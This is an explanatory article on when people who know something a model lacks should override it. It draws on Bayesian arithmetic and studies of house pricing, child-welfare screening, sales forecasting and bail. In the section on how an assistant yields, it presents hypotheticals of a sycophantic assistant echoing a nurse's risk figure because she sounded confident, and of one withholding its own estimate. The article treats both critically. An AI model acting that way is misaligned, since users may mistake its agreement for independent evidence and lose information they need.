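# Human-AI complementarity when the human holds private information the model lacks

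## What private information is and how it can improve on a model's prediction

People who use a model's prediction often have information about the case that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in 1954. A formula that is usually right about a certain man predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula, because the broken leg almost settles the question by itself and the formula does not account for it. Meehl still argued that people should seldom override a formula, that is, depart from its recommendation.

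The same situation now arises when a doctor reads an AI's diagnosis of a patient she has examined, or when a driver gets directions along a road he knows is flooded. Researchers who study such pairs hope for complementarity, in which the person and the model together outperform either one alone. They dispute how much complementarity depends on what only the person knows, and who should decide when the person and the model disagree.

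Private information is anything with predictive value that the person has and the model does not use. This includes facts that are hard to digitize and facts that someone could have entered but did not. It excludes details that have no bearing on the outcome, even if the person feels strongly that they matter. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, give the examples of a doctor who can see how a patient looks and moves and a judge who learns about a defendant by talking to him. Other writers call such facts unobservables, side information or contextual information.

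A person and a model can disagree about a case because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls the first information asymmetry and the second capability asymmetry. In an example of information asymmetry, a model reads the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist has also spoken to the patient and opened the medical record. The model can also be the one with more information, as when a driving assistant uses laser measurements that the driver cannot perceive. Under capability asymmetry, the model may detect variations in the X-ray that are too small for the eye to see, while the radiologist may reason about causes or recognize a condition after seeing only a few examples of it.

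Rastogi and colleagues list differing goals as another source of disagreement between a person and a model, one that is easy to mistake for private information. A bank's credit model predicts default, but the lender may also want to keep a long-standing client. He may approve a loan that the model scores badly even if he knows nothing extra about the risk of default. An override alone is therefore weak evidence that the person had private information.

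### Why the baseline matters

Hemmer and colleagues write the condition for complementarity as an inequality between losses, where a loss is the average error over a set of cases:

L(team) < min( L(person), L(AI) )

Their illustration has 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong. Both are wrong on 5, so the person is right on 8 of the decisions the AI gets wrong. A team that always followed whichever member was right would make only 5 errors. The team in the illustration makes 9, which is fewer than either member and 4 fewer than the AI, a 31% reduction. If the team had made 14 errors, it would still have beaten the person but done worse than the AI alone.

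The human and the AI may still be able to correct the 5 errors they share. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumor and an AI that finds no tumor, when the patient has a benign one. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan drove the AI's answer, or the AI receives what the radiologist knows of the patient's history, the two may reach the correct diagnosis, which they could not have done by choosing between their original answers.

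*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, where the combination outperforms the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is the same thing as complementarity. Augmentation is the weaker result because it can occur when the person contributes nothing. For example, someone who copied every answer from a more accurate model would do better than they would unaided, but the improvement would come entirely from the model.

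Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one research team's experiments, which show that an AI can make people more accurate without the combination beating the AI alone. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In a task of classifying images of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which is complementarity because the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

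Averages across many experiments show the same pattern as the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later built *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI experiments that AI agents carry out and update. As of October 2026, it put the advantage over humans alone at 0.53, from 1,955 results, and the shortfall against the better of the two at 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself.

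We can learn little from these averages about how much private information helps. The experiments vary widely, and neither meta-analysis reports whether combinations did better when the person knew something the model did not. Rastogi and colleagues criticize some experiments for ruling out private information by design, since they give the person and the model exactly the same material. Complementarity can also arise without private information. With the bird images, the person and the AI saw the same picture, and the gain came from capability asymmetry.

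Augmentation is still the right measure where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine. If a hospital must have a doctor sign every diagnosis, the relevant comparison is how well the doctor does with the AI and without it.

### When a private fact changes the decision

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital within a month. A home visit would help, but visits are expensive, and the hospital has calculated that one is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 30%. That figure is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. The patient gets no visit based on the model's estimate. But a nurse knows that the patient has nobody to fetch medicine.

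Odds make it easy to combine the two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then requires only a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is among patients who return ÷ how common it is among patients who do not)

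If the fact is six times as common among patients who return, the odds rise to 1.5 and the risk to 60%, so the nurse should visit. If it is only 1.5 times as common, the odds rise to 0.375 and the risk to 27%, which is still too low for a visit. The 30% threshold corresponds to odds of about 0.43, so a fact that multiplies this patient's odds by less than about 1.7 does not change the decision.

The same arithmetic can be laid out for 100 patients whom the model scores at 20%, of whom 20 do in fact return.

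| | Multiplier of 6 | Multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returning patients with nobody to fetch medicine | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Other patients with nobody to fetch medicine | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Risk for a patient with nobody | 60% | 27% |
| Risk for a patient with somebody | 10% | 18% |
| Patients who should get a visit | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, the model correctly predicts that 20 of the 100 patients will return, and the nurse adds a way to sort the patients into two groups. Her predictions are also better than the model's in both columns, because 27% and 18% are closer to the two groups' true return rates than a flat 20%. But her better predictions help patients or anyone else only when the multiplier is 6.

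The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting. Suppose a visit costs $300 and saves $1,000 if the patient would otherwise have returned, so the threshold for visiting is a 30% risk of return. Without the nurse's knowledge, the best policy is to visit nobody. With it, she makes 20 visits for $6,000 and prevents 12 returns, which saves $12,000. The net gain is $6,000 for the hundred patients. When the multiplier is 1.5, the gain is zero.

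The multiplier has to be estimated from patients whose inputs to the model are similar. If those inputs include whether the patient lives alone, the model's 20% already reflects part of what the nurse knows, so her fact should get a smaller multiplier than one estimated from all the hospital's patients. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on this overlap, measured as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

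Two modest pieces of evidence can support a much stronger conclusion together than either does alone if they overlap little. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not, and their errors are unrelated. A single flag multiplies the odds by 70, but this raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. That is too low to justify most treatments, so either judgment tested alone would look nearly useless for deciding whom to treat. When both flag the same person, the probability is 83.1%.

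### The Bayesian benchmark

A nurse who made perfect use of both the model's estimate and her own knowledge would never expect to do worse for having both. This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) states the theorem as saying that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but did not publish it, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

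The proof is short. Let *a* stand for an available act, *s* for a state of the world (the patient returns or does not) and *e* for what the evidence might turn out to be. U is the value of an act in a given state. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(e, s) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(e, s) U(a, s)

On the left, the agent waits for the evidence and picks the best act for each possible result, while on the right she picks one act to cover every result. The left side can never be smaller, because an agent who has seen the evidence can still do what she would have done without it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. It can do no worse than a government that must impose one regime everywhere, since it could always choose the same regime for all. The left side is strictly larger only if some possible result would change the act, which is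 why a multiplier of 1.5 was worth nothing to the hospital.

The theorem holds in expectation, so a particular tip can still mislead. Skyrms sets out its assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must not take time or close off other opportunities. Gathering it must also not disturb what is being investigated, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would, in Skyrms's example. And the agent must be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow dispute the theorem in some unusual cases, such as a glance at an unmarked clock face that leaves the viewer unsure exactly what she has seen. When the evidence is advice from an AI, the most important assumption is that the agent will use it correctly.

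There is also a gap between expecting to gain and gaining. Good's agent judges by her own probabilities, and if those are badly wrong she may welcome evidence that harms her. Amin and colleagues close the gap by supposing an ideal reasoner who knows how the outcome, her own information and the AI's signal really vary together. For common measures of error, such as squared error, they then prove that

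loss without the AI − loss with the AI = value of the AI's information − behavioral penalty

The loss without the AI is the loss a person would incur if she made the best use of what she knows. The value of the AI's information is how much an ideal reasoner would reduce that loss by adding the information to hers, and it cannot be negative. The behavioral penalty measures how much worse her actual decisions are than the ideal ones once she has the advice. If the advice makes her decisions worse, the penalty is larger than the value of the information, so the harm came from how she used the advice.

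An ideal reasoner would also never do worse than the AI alone, because she could adopt its answer. The average shortfall of 0.35 in the newer experiments therefore suggests that people misuse either the advice or their own knowledge, though misuse may not explain all of it. Some of those experiments score people on speed, and the theorem doesn't account for the time it takes to read advice.

The benchmark also explains why private information is special among the sources of complementarity. Two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and have the same facts reach the same probability. They have no capability asymmetry, so they can complement each other only if they have different facts. If the model already uses everything the nurse knows, even a perfect combination of the two gains nothing from her. Better models will probably erode the advantage people have through skill, as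 with the bird images, but a model cannot extract a fact that its data do not contain. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, a more capable AI draws more evidence from the pool available to it, but it cannot use evidence outside that pool until someone adds a new sensor or a new kind of record.

### What it means for an AI to yield

When a user disagrees with an AI assistant, the assistant can yield in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can revise its answer, as when a nurse explains that a patient has nobody to fetch medicine and the assistant raises its estimate of the risk from 20% to 60%. Or it can carry out the user's choice while keeping its own assessment. For example, if the nurse says only that she wants a visit booked, the assistant can book it and add that it still puts the risk at 20%, below the level at which a visit is usually worthwhile.

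An assistant can revise its answer without carrying out the user's choice, and it can carry out the choice without revising its answer. For example, it might accept that the risk is 60% but be unable to book the visit because the hospital reserves that decision for a doctor. The assistant needs evidence to justify revising its answer, but it can justify carrying out a choice simply because the choice is the user's to make.

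AI companies ask for something close to the second kind of yielding when they describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to speak frankly and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. OpenAI wants its models to follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for human autonomy as a reason.

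An assistant that books the visit without mentioning its 20% estimate does what the nurse asked but withholds evidence she could have considered with no extra effort. She may have confused this patient with another, and the low figure would have prompted her to check. By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner never expects to gain from missing such evidence. This is less clear for real users, because Amin and colleagues identify conditions under which a person who double-counts shared evidence decides better without the AI's signal.

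Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user without being given a reason to. A sycophantic assistant would tell the nurse that the risk is 60% because she sounded sure. She might then mistake its agreement for independent support, when it was based only on her own confidence. Askell and Carlsmith rule this out when they deny that helpfulness means "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". The commentator thezvi lists "Don't be sycophantic" among OpenAI's rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, along with a rule to highlight possible misalignments.

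A user's insistence can sometimes be evidence. If nurses who press for a visit have usually turned out to know something the assistant didn't, the assistant may raise its estimate before it hears what this nurse knows. The size of the increase should depend on those nurses' record, not on how firmly this nurse speaks.

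## The case for leaving the decision to the person who knows more

A model gives the same answer for any two cases with the same inputs. Suppose two patients have identical hospital records, but one has a daughter who fetches her medicine and the other has nobody. The model will give both the same score, and training it on more records of the same kind won't help. A nurse who has met the patients can tell them apart. Some argue that she should make the final decision because the model can't correct for information it lacks.

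*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from schools and child protection. A teacher notices a pupil's body language, and a worker on a child-abuse hotline hears the caller. The paper adds that models lack such impressions partly because they are hard to put into a database without losing important context. The case for letting the nurse make the final decision is strongest when she can't easily enter her fact. If she could, the hospital might let the model decide with the fact included.

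A nurse who knows something the model doesn't will still sometimes override it wrongly. The case for leaving the decision to her therefore holds only if her good overrides help more than her bad ones hurt.

### House prices with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues measured both the gains and the losses in an experiment on house prices. They took 15,474 listings from the data-science website Kaggle, with an average asking price of $703,120. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the listings. Its inputs were each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers withheld the listings' photographs from the model.

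They recruited 120 people online and randomly chose who would see the photographs. After removing outliers, including people who entered impossibly high prices, they analyzed 101 participants, 53 without photographs and 48 with them. Everyone priced the same 15 detached houses and saw the same table of facts that the model used. For each house, participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw the model's estimate, with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted it to produce the team's answer.

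The model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the asking price, was $163,080 on these houses. People working alone were off by $251,282 without the photograph and $200,510 with it. When they could adjust the model's estimate, their error fell to $160,095 without the photograph and $148,009 with it. Complementarity was clear only when people had the photograph, which the model lacked. Their adjusted estimates then beat the model's by $15,071 per house, or about 9%. Without the photograph, the improvement was only $2,985, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

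Even with the photographs, people working alone did $37,430 worse per house than the model. They knew more about each house, but the model had learned from about 12,000 priced listings. The experiment therefore supports giving people the final decision only if they start from the model's estimate and change it where they have reason to.

Hemmer and colleagues also split the possible improvement on the model into two parts. The inherent potential is the error that a team could remove by using the person's estimate for every house where it was closer than the model's. The collaborative potential is the remaining error, which the team could reduce only by finding a figure better than both estimates.

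For example, if a house is listed at $700,000 and the model prices it at $600,000 and the person at $740,000, their errors are $100,000 and $40,000. The inherent potential is therefore $60,000 and the collaborative potential is $40,000. If the person settles on $670,000, the error falls to $30,000, so the team has captured all of the inherent potential and $10,000 of the collaborative potential.

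The collaborative effect can also be negative. On another house, the model may be off by $20,000 and the person by much more. If the person changes the model's estimate so that it is off by $50,000, the collaborative effect is a loss of $30,000.

| Average per house | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent gain achieved | $14,468 | $27,860 |
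| Collaborative potential | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Collaborative gain achieved | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total gain over the model | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The photograph gave people more to contribute, and they also captured a larger share of the inherent potential, 45% with the photograph and 34% without it. Knowing they had extra information did not lead people to dismiss the model's advice, which Hemmer and colleagues had thought might happen.

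The collaborative figures are negative because participants in both groups, who had the final say, made some of the model's estimates worse. This outweighed what they gained by reaching estimates better than both original ones. The net loss was about $12,000 per house and did not differ significantly between the groups. In the group without photographs, it canceled most of the benefit from people's better estimates. The photograph nearly doubled that benefit.

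### When experimenters choose the missing information

Before the main experiment, Hemmer and colleagues ran a pilot study to check that the photographs would help people. Their result therefore describes how people use extra information already shown to be useful. We can't infer from it how often the extra information people have in ordinary work is as useful.

Holstein and colleagues ensured even more directly that the missing information was valuable. They showed 664 people eight facts about each house in a series from Ames, Iowa, along with a model's estimate of its sale price. The researchers had removed from the model the three facts that individually best predicted price, which were the rating of the house's material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Removing them cut the model's accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%.

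Participants practiced on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then priced 12 more without feedback. Their predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the true price than those of the model, which the researchers had weakened by removing three inputs. This is again complementarity in the sense that people improved on the model by using what it lacked, but the researchers could have restored those inputs.

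The heating data show why a fact missing from a model can add little when it is supplied. Heating alone predicts price well, but restoring it improved the model's accuracy by only 0.80 percentage points, because the other inputs already contained most of the same information. Participants relied on the finish rating and the number of bathrooms and mostly ignored heating. Feedback during practice probably helped them learn to do this. A nurse, by contrast, may wait a month to find out whether a patient returns to hospital, and may never find out what would have happened under the other decision.

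Holstein and colleagues also tested whether reminding people what the model could not see would make them more accurate. Some participants got a reminder only at the start, and others got one with every house. Neither group did significantly better overall than people who got no reminder. Among people with less experience browsing for homes, the single reminder increased errors. Even when people know that the model lacks a fact, they still have to work out how far to adjust its estimate.

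### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare how professionals treated correct and incorrect predictions. The county's child-welfare hotline staff decide whether to send each report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores reports from 1 to 20, using public records such as the family's past contact with child welfare and the courts. The staff also hear what the caller says, which the tool does not use.

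For some families, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared the staff's decisions with both scores. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of both groups.

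Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. The tool labeled the most serious reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all reports with the label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. The lower rate for mislabeled reports suggests that staff recognized some of the errors, but it was still above the 45% rate for all reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff corrected overestimates among reports with lower scores.

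The investigations give some evidence that the staff's corrections were sound. In the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. A social worker decided on services after visiting the home, but that decision is another judgment from within the child-welfare system and does not measure whether the child came to less harm.

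De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people should be free to contradict a model, because technical faults are always possible and every statistical model makes mistakes. A fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score. Their study is retrospective, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that affected the decisions.

The study also cannot show how much staff learned from callers and how much they looked up, because they still had access to the county's records, which held the correct values. Those values count as private information because the tool did not use them, but the county could end the staff's advantage by repairing the queries. The fault is therefore better evidence for keeping a person to check for bad inputs than for the broader claim about facts that no database holds. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned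 to read the records before the tool existed, and they ask whether later recruits would catch as many errors.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Colorado of a similar score, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The score relies mostly on the family's history with child protection. It cannot reflect the text of a new allegation, because that text never reaches the state's servers. Yet the allegation can determine the decision, much as the broken leg did in Meehl's example. A child whose family has a long history may get a high score, but social workers should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

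The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for a random selection of families and were free to ignore it. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

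The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. For example, investigators found injuries more often among the children whom teams selected when they could see the score. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it.

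The teams had the allegation for every family, whether or not they could see the score, so random assignment measures augmentation, the value of adding the score to what the teams already knew. To show complementarity, the researchers would also have needed a group of families for whom decisions were based on the score alone, which they considered legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed by itself and concluded that people using it would do better. That conclusion depends on their modeling and is less secure than the finding that the score helped the teams.

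### Which sales forecasts people improved

Company sales forecasting offers a test in which the private information comes from staff's ordinary work rather than being selected by an experimenter. Software forecasts a product's sales from its past sales, and staff adjust the forecast for things the software does not account for, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

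The three manufactured medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points. That modest improvement combines a large gain in accuracy from lowering forecasts with a substantial loss from raising them. The table gives the errors from an earlier paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

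| Average error as a percentage of actual sales | Software's forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered forecasts | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised forecasts | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, lowered forecasts | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, raised forecasts | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference mainly to optimism. Staff overestimated how much a promotion or price cut would increase sales, and colleagues in marketing encouraged them. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, because sales turned out lower than the software had forecast. But the median error for raised forecasts at the manufacturers fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have pushed up the average error.

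Large adjustments were also more useful than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they chose the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For reductions, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin explain that a forecaster who makes a large change risks embarrassment and so usually has reliable information. Many small changes seemed to be based on little information, as if staff made them to show that they were doing their job.

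The retailer's error of 64.9% is poor evidence that its staff misjudged demand. They often raised a forecast to the level of stock that would rarely run out, although the researchers were scoring them on expected sales. Like the lender who keeps a long-standing client, they had a different goal from the one set for the model. But they called these figures forecasts, so other managers could easily have mistaken them for predictions of sales.

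Private information may also have contributed less to the successful adjustments than it first appears. At the retailer, repeating the previous period's sales gave a more accurate forecast than either the software or the staff. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes have been correcting weak software rather than adding news about the market. Better software could make those corrections unnecessary.

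*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments to their software's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. The forecasters worked with promotional plans and customer reports that the software did not use, and many had years of practice, but their adjustments still did not reliably improve on the software's forecasts.

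The argument that a person should decide because she knows something the model doesn't therefore needs evidence about how people in that kind of work use the final say. The house-price experiments show that private information can produce complementarity, but not that it usually does, because their designers made sure the information was useful. The average shortfall in the 2024 meta-analysis and the field studies in which overrides did harm are reasons to doubt that it usually does. A company could learn more about its own staff by recording the reason for each adjustment and checking it against later sales, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend. In their survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

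## The case for limiting human overrides

Paul Meehl agreed that an observer who knows a man has broken his leg should ignore a formula that predicts he will go out. He objected to professionals who think they have found such an exception in too many of their cases. Anyone can confirm that a man's leg is in plaster, and people with a broken leg nearly always stay at home. Meehl thought psychologists seldom know anything so clear about a patient. In his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he concluded that they should override a formula if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

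Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well in practically all of them. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

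A clinician's overrides can add errors even if she catches every real exception. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 cases, something like a broken leg makes it wrong, and in the other 980 it is right 75% of the time. The clinician spots all 20 exceptions and reverses the formula. But she also mistakenly sees such exceptions in 100 of the other cases, where reversing the formula corrects 25 predictions and spoils 75. In total, her overrides correct 45 predictions and spoil 75, so she makes 30 more errors than if she had always followed the formula.

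If p is the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases, each false alarm costs 2p − 1 correct predictions on average. The clinician therefore breaks even at

false alarms per real exception = 1 / (2p − 1)

If the formula is right 75% of the time, she can tolerate two false alarms for each real exception. If it is right 90% of the time, she can tolerate only 1.25, so a better formula leaves less room for mistaken overrides. This assumes that all errors are equally serious. Many more false alarms are acceptable if missing a real exception could kill someone and a false alarm means an hour's observation.

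Dawes, Faust and Meehl cite a study in which clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time unaided and 75% when they could see the formula's answer, while inexperienced clinicians were right 63% and 68% of the time. Both groups would have done better by copying the formula. But the clinicians had no private information, because they worked from the same test results as the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also acknowledge that clinicians who overrode the formula less often might outperform it, and say that nobody had studied this adequately.

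### When clinicians had more data than the formula

William Grove and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2000, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behavior. Fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

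Clinicians sometimes had more data than the rule, and the evidence on whether this helped them is mixed. In a 1996 article on the same body of research, Grove and Meehl counted only eight studies that favored the clinician. They attributed these to chance combined with the extra data the clinicians had received, which implies that private information can matter. But the 2000 meta-analysis also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, where a clinician would expect to learn what is not in the file.

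Both findings make sense if extra data help only when they are predictive and the clinician gives them the right weight. A clinician may give too much weight to vivid impressions from an interview and neglect duller facts that predict better. Most of these studies compared a clinician working alone with a rule working alone, so they don't directly measure what happens when a clinician sees the rule's answer and can override it.

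### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Bail decisions provide much larger samples. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from the defendant's criminal record, current charge and similar facts, then tested it on cases not used in training.

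The model predicted a 62.6% risk of failing to appear for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The released group was very risky, though the judges may have known something reassuring about some of its members.

Decisions to jail someone are much harder to check. A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the data include outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision-maker let through. As a result, a judge's override can eventually be checked if she releases someone the model recommended jailing, but not if she jails someone it recommended releasing.

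For example, suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear, a rate of 20%. An analyst who assumes the other 40 were equally risky will estimate that 8 of them would have failed to appear. But perhaps the judge jailed those 40 because she noticed signs that they planned to flee, and 20 of them would have done so. Because the analyst can't observe what the jailed defendants would have done, he would count some of her good decisions as needless jailings, and her private information would look worthless even though she used it well.

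Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Court schedules assigned cases more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. A stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. The lenient judges did release such defendants, so those defendants' outcomes are known.

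The stricter judges chose their additional detainees from all levels of predicted risk. They jailed defendants at a rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk first, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the rate only 6.3 points.

The paper's best-known figures depend on a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants, if released, would have failed to appear as often as released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing defendants strictly by predicted risk would cut failures to appear by about 25% with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by about 42% with no more failures to appear. They report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges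 might have seen.

They also tested whether private information helped judges by training a second model to predict each release decision from the recorded facts alone. If real judges depart from their usual pattern because of useful private information, they should outperform this model. The model did better by a wide margin. The judges may still have had some useful knowledge, but the model also smooths out their moods and the differences between one judge and another, so inconsistency could have outweighed that knowledge. Overall, the judges' departures from the pattern did more harm than good.

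The New York judges had not seen the researchers' model, so the study compares judges with the model but does not test what judges would do if they could see its prediction and override it.

### Judges who saw a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

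A judge may override a recommendation because she is more lenient than the people who set it, even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier. To separate leniency from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among the people she released with the rate among the 85% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges in the city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge pursuing another goal was departing from her instructions.

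The comparison requires outcomes for people the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. Here too the assignment of cases was close to random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the outcomes of those defendants show roughly how the whole low-score group behaves when free. For groups that no judge released in full, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have behaved or that none would.

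An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. The judges were therefore jailing people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Because the judges jailed 17% of defendants, releasing everyone would still increase total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

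The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the data predicted her performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise. To see how the better judges differed, Angelova and colleagues divided all the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group is broader than the top 10% because it includes judges whose results were uncertain.

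| | Low-skill judges | High-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm's | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Compared with an imitation of their own decisions | Worse | Better |
| Change in release rate after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime | Down 5.6 points | No significant change |
| Given more weight in a survey about setting bail | Race and other demographic facts | Mental health, drug use and finances |

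The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way, but they differed in how they treated facts it left out. The low-skill judges were much less likely to release someone who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whose report included an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct.

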